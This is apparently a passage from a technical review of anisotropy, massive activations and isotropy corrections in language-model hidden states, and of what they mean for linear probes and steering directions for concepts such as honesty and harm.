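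*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) adds evidence from Pythia-410M. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. The raw gradients that sustain the large coordinates are about a hundred times too weak to offset this shrinkage, but they are strong enough after Adam scales them. The paper also cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained on a trillion tokens with another optimiser and did not develop the usual outliers.

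Which coordinates become extreme is largely random. Three training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds had none of their top three coordinates in common. In the standard run, the top three had stopped changing by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

A rotation leaves every cosine and the covariance spectrum unchanged. The rotation experiments therefore help explain why a dominant direction coincides with a coordinate, but not why the hidden states have one.

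### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

In 2024 Nathan Godey and colleagues argued that anisotropy is inherent to transformers. They found high average cosine similarity between representations in language models that work with characters instead of words, and in transformers for speech and images. The long tail of rare words can't be the only cause of anisotropy if models without one are also anisotropic.

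In a reply published the same year, *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer showed that the larger Pythia models are close to isotropic and traced this to what those models learn in their final LayerNorm. This rules out the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic. It doesn't undermine Godey and colleagues' evidence that anisotropy arises without rare words, so the remaining question is which training conditions favour it.

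A model can have massive activations even if its representations are isotropic in this sense. McClendon and colleagues studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that, in fully trained models, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest at the sink token. These values barely affect a cosine averaged over random pairs because they occur at so few tokens, and models usually cancel them before the last layer.

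### Artefact or function?

To test whether language models need massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
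| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention outputs gated by the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No training on predictions with short contexts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changes to normalisation removed most of the massive activations while the sinks remained. Training only on long contexts did roughly the reverse. None of the changes made predictions worse, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the standard design causes the two phenomena to occur together. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already trained a small GPT-2 with an explicit learned bias in each attention head. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations.

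These results are compatible with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B when its massive activations are set to zero, because a finished model can depend on something that a different recipe would have made unnecessary. The dependence also varies between models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds, by holding the three most extreme coordinates fixed in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, that their causal role in attention sinks depends on the architecture.

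Large values may also be useful during training. Every later token that attends to the first token sends a gradient back to it, and these gradients accumulate. When a gradient passes backwards through normalisation, it shrinks in proportion to the length of the hidden state, so a very long first vector limits the total. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time in a model with 51 million parameters. The gradient changed as expected from the vector's overall length, and removing the most extreme coordinate had no additional effect.

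Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested one version of the artefact explanation, that models develop these extremes because a single hidden state has to serve as both scratch space and final answer. Vemula split the hidden state into two channels. Layers could write to and erase from a scratch channel, but could only add to a protected channel, from which the model read its predictions. If the double role caused the extremes, the protected channel should have stayed free of them.

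It did not in models with either 160 million or 290 million parameters. In the larger model, the top coordinate of the protected channel was 7 times the median size, compared with 28 times in a standard model. But it was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, whereas the standard model's top coordinate was not especially large there. A stronger penalty on adding to the protected channel raised this ratio from 3.4 to 4.7. Prediction error was about the same in all versions.

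Vemula takes this as evidence that the extreme coordinate has a function, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The protected channel receives its content from the scratch channel through a learned map that starts out as an exact copy, and the same coordinate was extreme in both, so the protected channel could have inherited it. Attention also still relied mainly on the scratch channel, where a sink would be as useful as before. Given that the models were small and each version was trained only once, the result counts against the double-role explanation but not against the evidence that normalisation is responsible.

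### Topic coordinates in "Embracing Anisotropy"

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) propose that extreme coordinates hold specialised knowledge. They used 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to identify important coordinates, and another 50 per subject to evaluate them. They then set one coordinate at a time to zero at every layer.

Removing the single most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered average accuracy by 14.6 points in Gemma-2-2B, from 56.5% to 42.0%. In Qwen-3-8B, it lowered accuracy by 51.3 points to 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. These figures somewhat overstate the typical damage because Roh and colleagues used the same 50 questions to choose the worst coordinate and to measure the loss.

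They also ranked coordinates by average size on the separate identification questions, which avoids this problem. Under this ranking, removing the largest coordinate lowered the score by 11.4 points in Gemma and 37.6 in Qwen, while removing the fifth largest lowered it by only 3.4 and 0.2. These models clearly depend heavily on a few large coordinates.

It is less clear that they matter because they hold knowledge. Coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B ranks first in both biology and mathematics. It reaches about 2,048 at the marker that opens the text, and 130 to 150 on words such as "biology", "Krebs" and "mathematics". It also reaches 131 on "school" and 118 on "questions". Other coordinates look more specialised:

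- 2106 responds to biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation".
- 1046 responds to numbers and mathematical symbols.
- 1068 responds to function words such as "the" and "is".
- 1645 responds to the wording of the instructions.

Roh and colleagues used a language model to sort the top 100 tokens for several coordinates into categories, and told it to prefer subject categories where relevant. It labelled 84% of the tokens for coordinate 334 in the biology questions as biological.

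Setting a coordinate to zero removes both its constant part and any information it carries about the topic. The LLaMA2 experiments show that losing the constant part alone can ruin a model, so the large losses in Gemma and Qwen might have nothing to do with topic. Replacing each coordinate with its average would separate the two effects. A control experiment offers some support for specialisation. In Gemma, removing the fifth-ranked coordinate for a subject lowered the score by 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 points when the coordinate came from a randomly chosen other subject's fifth rank.

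Roh and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-2B towards correct answers. For each subject, they took the mean difference in activations between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. They added this vector either in full or only in the 100 to 500 largest coordinates, out of 2,304. The restricted version did better in 34 of the 57 subjects, worse in 5 and the same in 18. Its average gain was 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 for full steering.

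That lead depends heavily on tuning. For each subject, Roh and colleagues reported the setting that scored best on the test questions, and the restricted method had five times as many settings to choose from. With the number of coordinates fixed at 100, the restricted method's average gain was 1.47 points, against 1.51 for full steering. With 500 coordinates, it gained 2.07 points and did better in 21 subjects and worse in 11. In a set of 50 questions, each answer is worth two points, so many of these wins are differences of only one or two answers. The results suggest that much of a useful steering vector can lie in the larger coordinates, but the coordinates used include hundreds that aren't rogue.

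### What this means for values

The roles these studies identify for individual extreme coordinates are position, punctuation, token frequency, question format and topic, none of which is a value concept. But the usual method is to look at which tokens make a coordinate large, and this works best for properties of single words. Honesty depends on how a whole answer relates to what the model represents as true, so a coordinate for honesty might not be recognizable from its top tokens.

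The result most relevant to values comes from MMLU's Moral Scenarios, a set of questions about whether people in short stories acted wrongly. In Gemma-2-9B, Roh and colleagues raised accuracy from 32% to 48% with restricted steering and to 38% with full steering. Restricted steering raised accuracy by at most two percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and OLMo-2-1B. The steering vector separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so even the gain in Gemma doesn't show that a coordinate encodes moral wrongness.

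A massive activation that stays constant also cancels out of a mean difference, because it appears equally in both averages. But it may not cancel if activations are first averaged over all the tokens in each text and the texts differ in length. In LLaMA2-7B, a first-token value of about 2,557 adds 51 to the average over a 50-token text and 26 over a 100-token text. If the honest examples in a dataset are shorter than the dishonest ones, the resulting "honesty direction" could have a component of about 25 that reflects only length, in a model where a typical value is 0.2. Leaving out the first token removes most of this error, although in models like LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break can cause the same problem.

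## Isotropy corrections and what they gain or lose

An isotropy correction is a transformation or training penalty that spreads a set of vectors more evenly across directions. Researchers first developed these corrections for word and sentence vectors, where they often brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of meaning. But they can lower accuracy on classification, which is closer to what a probe for harm or honesty does. Their effect also depends on whether a researcher corrects a copy of the vectors or changes the model itself.

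### What each correction does

Most corrections use the mean μ and covariance matrix C of a sample of vectors. They differ in which part of the anisotropy they remove.

| Correction | Operation | Effect on common offset | Effect on variance spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | h − μ | Removes it | None |
| Standardisation | (hₖ − μₖ) / σₖ for each coordinate k | Removes it | Gives every coordinate a variance of 1 but leaves correlations |
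| All-but-the-top | Subtract μ, then the component along each of the top D principal directions | Removes it | Sets the D largest variances to zero |
| Whitening | Subtract μ, then divide by the standard deviation along each principal direction | Removes it | Makes all variances equal |
| Per-cluster removal | Group the vectors, then apply all-but-the-top within each group | Removes each group's own offset | Removes each group's top directions |
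| CosReg | Penalise average cosine during training | Shrinks it | Almost none |
| I-STAR | Penalise or reward a low IsoScore during training | Not a target | Flattens or skews it |

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation because it stops rogue dimensions from dominating cosine similarity. But it can't remove a dominant direction that runs across several coordinates. For example, if two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, the variance is 1.98 along one diagonal and 0.02 along the other, and standardisation doesn't change this.

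*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) suggests removing the directions with the most variance, about one for every hundred coordinates. Noise reduction usually removes the directions with the least variance instead.

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, derive whitening from the decomposition C = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and Λ holds their variances:

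h̃ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (h − μ)

Multiplying by Uᵀ turns each principal direction into a coordinate, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Keeping only the first k coordinates gives a shorter vector. A variant called ZCA whitening rotates the full result back towards the original coordinates, which leaves all cosines the same. Whitening enlarges low-variance directions, along with any noise they contain. For example, it multiplies a direction with a variance of 0.0001 by 100.

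Whitened vectors can still have a lot of structure, because whitening standardises only the mean and covariance. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, rotated whitened word vectors to make their coordinates as independent as possible. Many of the resulting axes had recognisable meanings. For example, "ferrari" scored high on one axis for cars and another for Italian things.

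*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) corrects each cluster separately because different kinds of token, such as verbs and punctuation, form clusters with different dominant directions.

CosReg is the cosine penalty that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, compare it with their own penalty, I-STAR:

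CosReg loss = prediction loss + λ · average cosine

I-STAR loss = prediction loss + λ · (1 − IsoScore*)

IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore that stays accurate on small batches. A positive λ makes the vectors more isotropic, and a negative λ makes them less isotropic. After training with CosReg, three models scored only 0.004 to 0.007 on IsoScore*, so CosReg had shifted the mean without evening out the variance.

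Contrastive training teaches a model to give matching texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that this training also spreads variance more evenly.

### Early gains on similarity tasks

The best-known evidence for isotropy corrections dates from 2017 to 2021 and comes from tests on word vectors and small models such as BERT and GPT-2. People rate how similar two words or sentences are, and the score is usually the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities of the corresponding vectors, multiplied by 100.

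Mu and Viswanath removed the mean and two or three top directions from two sets of word vectors. Scores rose in 13 of 14 word-similarity comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. On sentence similarity, the average score rose from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe but only from 60.9 to 61.5 for word2vec.

Rajaee and Pilehvar found much larger gains on STS-B, a standard sentence-similarity benchmark.

| Model | Uncorrected | All-but-the-top | Per-cluster removal |
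|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.8 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| BERT-base | 47.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 56.0 | 70.1 | 71.4 |

Su and colleagues started from a better way of extracting sentence vectors from BERT-base, which scored 59.0 on the same benchmark, STS-B. Whitening raised the score to 68.2 when they estimated the mean and covariance from other sentences, and to 71.3 when they used the benchmark's own sentences without the ratings. On another benchmark, SICK-R, these two versions of whitening lowered the score from 63.8 to 63.6 and 60.6. Whitening helped much less on STS-B when BERT had already been trained to compare sentences, raising the score from 77.6 to 78.7.

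The directions that these corrections remove help explain the gains. Mu and Viswanath found that the top two directions largely track how common a word is. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that the top directions for punctuation and words like "the" reflect sentence structure, and that tense outweighs meaning in the vectors for verbs. In BERT, the average distance between two uses of a verb was 14.2 if they shared a tense but not a meaning, and 14.9 if they shared a meaning but not a tense. Removing the top directions changed these distances to 10.5 and 10.3, so the uses that shared a meaning became the closer pair on average.

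Since a constant offset hardly changes how pairs rank by cosine, most of the improvement probably came from removing variance unrelated to meaning, such as word frequency. This is evidence that cosine was a poor way to compare these vectors, but not that the models failed to represent meaning.

### The conflict with clusters

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that isotropy is incompatible with good classification. Their argument runs as follows:

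1. The variance along a direction is half the average squared distance between pairs of points along it. Making the variance high in every direction therefore pushes points apart.
2. Good clusters need points with the same label to be close together and points with different labels to be far apart. The silhouette score measures this as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to others with its label and b is its average distance to the nearest other label's points.
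3. Isotropy therefore favours large distances between all pairs, while clustering favours small distances between pairs with the same label.
4. A linear classifier scores a point by its dot product with one vector per label. Training pulls each point towards its own label's vector and away from the others, so at the ideal optimum all points with the same label coincide.
5. A linear classifier's objective therefore conflicts with isotropy in the same way.

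The third step does not strictly follow, because IsoScore measures how variance is divided among directions, so doubling every distance leaves it unchanged. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the term that accounts for this. Their conclusion holds if there are two labels and the points with each label collapse to a single point, because all the variance then lies along one line and IsoScore is 0.

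However, a probe doesn't need such tight clusters. Suppose hidden states have 1,000 coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for an equal number of harmless ones, and the other 999 vary independently with a variance of 1. The variance is the same in every direction, so IsoScore is 1, and a probe that uses the first coordinate makes no errors. The silhouette score is about 0.001, because the other coordinates account for nearly all the distance between points. Strict isotropy therefore rules out tight clusters of the two kinds of request, but still allows a linear encoding of the difference between them.

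To test the argument, Mickus and colleagues trained existing word and sentence vectors directly, along with a linear classifier, on four tasks. Over 1,000 updates, clustering improved and isotropy fell, with correlations between the two of −0.81 to −0.98. They found the same pattern on eight further tasks with three sentence models. The experiments show what classification training does when it can move every vector freely, but without held-out data they don't show that less isotropic vectors classify new examples better.

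Rudman and Eickhoff did test new examples. They fine-tuned three small models, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks using I-STAR with a negative λ, which made the hidden states less isotropic. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, scores rose for 21 of the 27 model-task pairs, fell for 5 and stayed the same for 1. Only three of the gains exceeded one point, and I-STAR had extra settings to tune. The results are therefore better evidence that fine-tuned models don't need isotropy than that reducing it helps much. They also don't show what would happen if a model were trained with an isotropy penalty from the start.

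Mickus and colleagues use the conflict between isotropy and clustering to explain why studies disagree about whether isotropy helps. Similarity tasks need a graded ranking, which clusters interrupt with sudden jumps, while classification benefits from clusters. The division isn't perfect, since Rajaee and Pilehvar raised BERT's average score on six classification tasks from 61.2 to 63.2 by removing dominant directions from each cluster, using a small neural network as the classifier.

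### Tests since 2025

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, tested corrections on modern text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single unit-length vector. Removing the component along the mean direction, then rescaling each vector to unit length, clearly improved classification in 29 of 38 models and clearly harmed it in none. They had deliberately added models with a large mean, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. They also compared milder and stronger corrections in five models across several hundred tasks. The changes below are in percentage points.

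| Model | Length of mean | Mean direction removed | Top principal direction removed | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Subtracting the mean without restoring the length changed the scores by at most 0.14 points. Such a small change is expected for classification, because a linear classifier with a constant term can offset any shift. Restoring the length afterwards nearly doubles the differences between vectors in e5-large-instruct. If a classifier penalises large weights, these larger differences weaken the penalty, which may explain part of the gain.

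*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) had already advised against whitening for classification. It found mixed effects on sentence similarity and conjectured that whitening helps only before fine-tuning. That conjecture fits the small gain Su and colleagues found in the version of BERT fine-tuned to compare sentences.

Corrections can still help with search and data selection in decoder models, which generate text. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) standardised the text vectors from a frozen decoder model whose average cosine was 0.946, which raised the share of searches with the right match in the top ten from 47.5% to 59.0%. When the text was given in the model's own prompt format, the average cosine was only 0.61 to 0.64, and standardising raised the share from 59.3% to 62.6%. Using the right format alone therefore helped about as much as standardising alone. *On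 Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened vectors from Llama-2-7B to choose training examples, and got the best results by keeping 768 of the 4,096 dimensions.

### Correcting a copy or changing the model

Whitening a saved copy of the hidden states does not change the model's behaviour. If the variance is above zero in every direction, whitening is also reversible and so loses no information, whereas removing the top directions discards some.

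It is even possible to whiten the vectors inside a model without changing its predictions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves this for the vector z that the unembedding matrix W reads. If G is any invertible matrix, such as a whitening matrix, then replacing z with Gz and W with WG⁻¹ gives the same scores:

(WG⁻¹)(Gz) = Wz

Subtracting the mean as well requires adding a constant to each token's score. The proof shows that two models can make identical predictions with very different isotropy. It doesn't cover corrections made in the middle of a network while the later layers stay the same.

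Coskun and colleagues tested that case in five decoder models answering multiple-choice science questions. In each model, isotropy fell sharply between two layers, and the hidden states at the last prompt token began to cluster by answer letter. They removed the top ten principal directions either just before or just after the drop.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with removal before the drop | Accuracy with removal after the drop | Variance in top ten, before | Variance in top ten, after |
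|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.9% | 77.3% | 41.0% | 57% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 85.2% | 82.4% | 38% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 69.4% | 45.4% | 33% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 57.2% | 43.6% | 39% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 62.3% | 35.4% | 40% | 45% |

Coskun and colleagues take this as evidence that the drop in isotropy itself matters for performance. But removing the top ten directions raised isotropy at both layers and seriously hurt performance only after the drop. A simpler explanation is that these directions by then encoded the chosen answer, so removing them erased it. In Qwen3-8B, the clusters formed again about five layers later than usual, and accuracy largely recovered. Rescaling the ten directions instead of removing them would help separate the two explanations.

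They also report a correlation of −0.84 between the change in isotropy and accuracy across tasks and prompt formats, so larger drops in isotropy accompanied higher accuracy. Task difficulty alone could produce this correlation. On MMLU-Pro, the hardest test, accuracy ranged from 14% to 52% and isotropy usually rose slightly, perhaps because the models had not converged on an answer.

A correction inside a model can also fail. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, changed how a small Mamba model updates its internal state, so that new information entered more nearly at right angles to the existing state. Without retraining, the average cosine stayed at 0.9999 and the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

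They also blame the high cosine for a probe's labelling all 1,043 sentences in a grammar test as acceptable. Their other results count against this explanation. Another set of vectors from the same model also had an average cosine of 0.9999, yet a probe on those vectors did much better than chance on the grammar test. The vectors that failed on grammar still gave 79% accuracy on sentiment. Subtracting the mean before training the probe would test the explanation directly.

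### Which results apply to value concepts

Subtracting a common mean from every hidden state doesn't change a mean difference, because the common mean cancels out, as a constant massive activation does. Mu and Viswanath found that scores on word analogies, which also rely on differences between vectors, improved by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and they suggest this cancellation as the reason. The large gains on sentence similarity are therefore a poor guide to how much a correction would improve an honesty direction.

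Removing top directions is riskier. If half the prompts in a dataset are harmful and half are harmless, this difference may be one of the largest sources of variance. All-but-the-top could then delete the harm direction, as it seems to have deleted the answer letters in Coskun and colleagues' experiment.

Whitening changes the cosine between two concept directions, because it amounts to choosing a different inner product. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses it only for analysis, to compare a safety direction S with another direction R:

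whitened cosine = RᵀC⁻¹S / √(RᵀC⁻¹R · SᵀC⁻¹S)

The result falls from 0.47 at layer 0 to about zero at layer 9 and −0.23 at layer 30. The covariance C comes from 600 hidden states, half from harmful requests and half from ordinary ones, with a small constant added to every variance so that C has an inverse. A sample of 600 covers at most 599 directions, and current models have at least a thousand coordinates. Outside those directions, the added constant alone determines how much weight the comparison gives to any difference. The contrast between harmful and ordinary requests also adds to C, so whitening shrinks the direction under study.

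Whitening can determine whether a measured social bias appears. Embedding association tests compare cosines between groups of words. The health test compares terms for mental and physical illnesses with words meaning temporary and permanent. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), whitening raised the health effect size in GPT-2 from −0.01 to 1.55, while one version of RoBERTa lost a significant effect on the same test. Results for age were stable in six of seven models. The number of changed results didn't simply follow the average cosine, since a RoBERTa model with an average of 0.95 and GloVe with 0.19 each had only one. The new association in GPT-2 could be real and previously hidden by high-variance directions, or it could come from low-variance noise that whitening enlarged. Checking whether the association also affects GPT-2's text would help distinguish these explanations.

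## Whether an uneven space can prevent linear encoding

Stretching a space, however unevenly, can't remove a linear encoding, because a probe can undo the stretch exactly. The encoding is lost only if a direction disappears, if noise or rounding overwhelms the signal, or if too many concepts share too few dimensions.

### Why stretching leaves linear readouts intact

Let A be any invertible matrix, such as one that multiplies some directions by 1,000 and divides others by 1,000. If a probe with weights w reads a concept from hidden states h, then a second probe reads it equally well from the stretched states Ah:

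w·h = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah)

Here A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. The new weights give every hidden state the same score as before, so accuracy, AUROC and average error don't change. The argument also works in reverse, so whitening can't create a linear encoding that wasn't already there.

Yao and colleagues sorted the common measures of geometry by the transformations that leave them unchanged. Almost everything called "anisotropy" depends on the choice of coordinates.

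| Property | Any invertible matrix | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of an accurate linear readout | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Exact rank of centred hidden states | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cosine, effective rank, participation ratio, intrinsic dimension | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lengths and distances | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |

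In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested this in trained networks by multiplying a hidden layer by an invertible matrix D and the next layer's weights by D⁻¹, so that the two cancelled out. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. In an image classifier, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others gave 37% of images a different nearest neighbour, again without changing any prediction.

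In both networks, the next step after the hidden layer was a plain matrix multiplication. A transformer normalises its hidden states before using them, so stretching them in the middle of the network would usually change its output. But attention allows a similar transformation. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying a head's queries by an invertible matrix Λ and its keys by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves every attention score unchanged. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys allow fewer such matrices, but still enough to change the cosines between keys.

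*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a related "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with the same output distribution or in none.

### A clear signal on a faint axis

Low effective rank doesn't mean information is missing. Suppose hidden states vary along one axis with a standard deviation of 100. On a second axis, honest answers are centred at 0.01 and an equal number of dishonest answers at −0.01, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.001.

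The second axis has a variance of about 0.0001, compared with 10,000 for the first, so it holds about one part in 10⁸ of the total. The participation ratio is 1.00000002, and the cosine between two hidden states is almost always close to 1 or −1, whether or not both come from honest answers. Yet the two groups lie 20 standard deviations apart along the second axis, so a probe that reads it makes practically no errors.

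Whitening this space moves the groups to about ±1 and raises the standard deviation within each to about 0.1. They are still 20 standard deviations apart. In general, if Δ is the mean difference and Σ the covariance within each group, the separation is:

separation² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

An invertible matrix A changes Δ to AΔ and Σ to AΣAᵀ, and the changes cancel out. The signal's size relative to the variation within each group therefore matters, not its share of the total variance. This is consistent with the finding that OLMo-2 7B still answered 97% of science questions correctly without its top 50 principal directions.

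The faint axis may still be hard to find, because logistic regression needs a weight of 500 to turn ±0.01 into scores of ±5, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks them toward zero.

### Lost directions, noise and small samples

The invariance argument fails if the matrix isn't invertible. LayerNorm is a small example because it subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates. If two hidden states differ only by a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1), this step makes them identical, and no layer that takes its input through LayerNorm can distinguish them. LayerNorm's subtraction removes only this one direction out of thousands, and RMSNorm doesn't remove it. More generally, hidden states of exact rank r support at most r independent linear readouts, but a single concept such as honesty needs only one.

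Noise added later is a more realistic problem. A matrix that shrinks the signal and the existing noise together leaves the groups equally separable, but it doesn't shrink noise that enters afterwards. Suppose a later layer adds unrelated values with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the faint axis. The groups are then only 0.2 standard deviations apart, and if the values are normally distributed, the best threshold on that axis classifies just 54% of them correctly. A probe could do better only if other directions also carried the added values, so that it could subtract them.

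Small samples cause the opposite error, in which a probe seems to find an encoding that doesn't exist. With d coordinates, a linear classifier can perfectly separate any d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. A probe on 4,096 coordinates would therefore fit 600 texts without error even if a researcher had labeled them by flipping a coin. Only accuracy on new texts is evidence of an encoding. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Simon Kornblith and colleagues that no similarity measure unchanged by all invertible maps can distinguish two representations if both have full rank and at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

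### Numerical precision

The algebra assumes exact numbers, but many models run in bfloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.5 apart. If one coordinate holds both a constant 100 and a signal of ±0.01, then 100.01 and 99.99 both round to 100, and the signal disappears.

The same signal survives easily if it has its own coordinate, because bfloat16 values near 0.01 are only about 0.00006 apart. The choice of axes therefore affects precision, although it would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Rotating the two axes of the honesty example by 45 degrees would give two large coordinates that differ by about 0.014. When they lie between 64 and 128, they round to the same number about 97% of the time.

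Massive activations are an extreme case. The largest in LLaMA2-7B averages about 2,557. In that range, bfloat16 values are 16 apart, so adding less than 8 to a stored value would have no effect. This loss of precision is limited to a few coordinates at a few tokens, while a typical concept direction spreads over many coordinates. The rotation experiment in the 200-million-parameter model is also reassuring, since mixing large and small values barely changed that model's error.

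### Many concepts in few dimensions

A space with room for one concept may not have room for thousands. If concept i has a direction fᵢ of length one and a strength aᵢ, the hidden state is the sum of all the vectors aᵢfᵢ. Reading concept j along its own direction gives:

fⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fⱼ·fᵢ), summed over all other concepts i

The second term is interference. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes how superposition keeps it small by using almost perpendicular directions. The cosine between random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so k other active concepts of strength 1 produce interference of about √(k/d). With 40 active concepts and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 almost always distinguishes a strength of 1 from 0. With 100 dimensions, the interference is 0.63 and the same threshold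 is wrong about 21% of the time.

The total number of concepts can be much larger than the number active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if a linear readout must recover each one. Non-linear readouts allow a layer to store even more features.

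In this calculation, d should be the number of directions that can carry a signal above the level of noise and rounding, not the effective rank. Stretching the space changes the overlaps fⱼ·fᵢ, as Cain notes, but a probe with adjusted weights gets the same scores as before. A skewed spectrum therefore reduces capacity only if it pushes directions below the level of noise and rounding.

### The limit on output scores

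The output layer has a firm limit on rank. Let z be the normalised final hidden state. Stacking the vectors z for many contexts into a matrix Z and the unembedding vectors u(y) into a matrix U gives all the scores at once:

scores = ZUᵀ

The rank of this matrix can't exceed d, the number of coordinates in z. LLaMA-2-7B has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so it can't produce every possible pattern of scores. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. In an extreme case, z has one dimension and three tokens have the unembedding vectors −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −z, 0 and z, so the middle token can never be the single most likely one.

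The bottleneck restricts which combinations of next-token probabilities a model can express, but it doesn't prevent a binary concept such as harm from having a direction. Only a lower exact rank tightens the bound, so a low effective rank isn't enough.

### The causal inner product

If stretching can change every cosine without changing the output, it's unclear which cosines between concepts mean anything. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes choosing the inner product so that "causally separable" concepts, meaning those that can vary independently, are perpendicular. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

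For two concept vectors p and q built from differences between unembedding vectors, such as u("queen") − u("king"), their inner product is:

⟨p, q⟩ = pᵀK⁻¹q

K is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every vocabulary token weighted equally. K also converts a probe into a steering vector. If p is a probe for a concept in the final hidden state, adding K⁻¹p to that state should change the concept without changing separable ones.

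The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- Each concept is binary, and a single output token determines its value.
- There are d mutually separable concepts whose vectors span the space, which would mean 4,096 of them in LLaMA-2-7B.
- For a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any concept separable from it.

Even these don't determine a unique inner product, because they leave d numbers free, one for each spanning concept. Park, Choe and Veitch set all of them to 1 without a principled reason.

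They tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, mostly grammatical ones such as verb endings, along with translations and word frequency. For 26 of them, word pairs pointed in a common direction far more consistently than random pairs did. Most of the separable concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other under the causal inner product. Steering also worked in examples. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

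The causal inner product's advantage over the ordinary dot product is less clear. In LLaMA-2-7B, the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular, although it did badly with word frequency. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed while the causal inner product still worked, perhaps because Gemma uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding.

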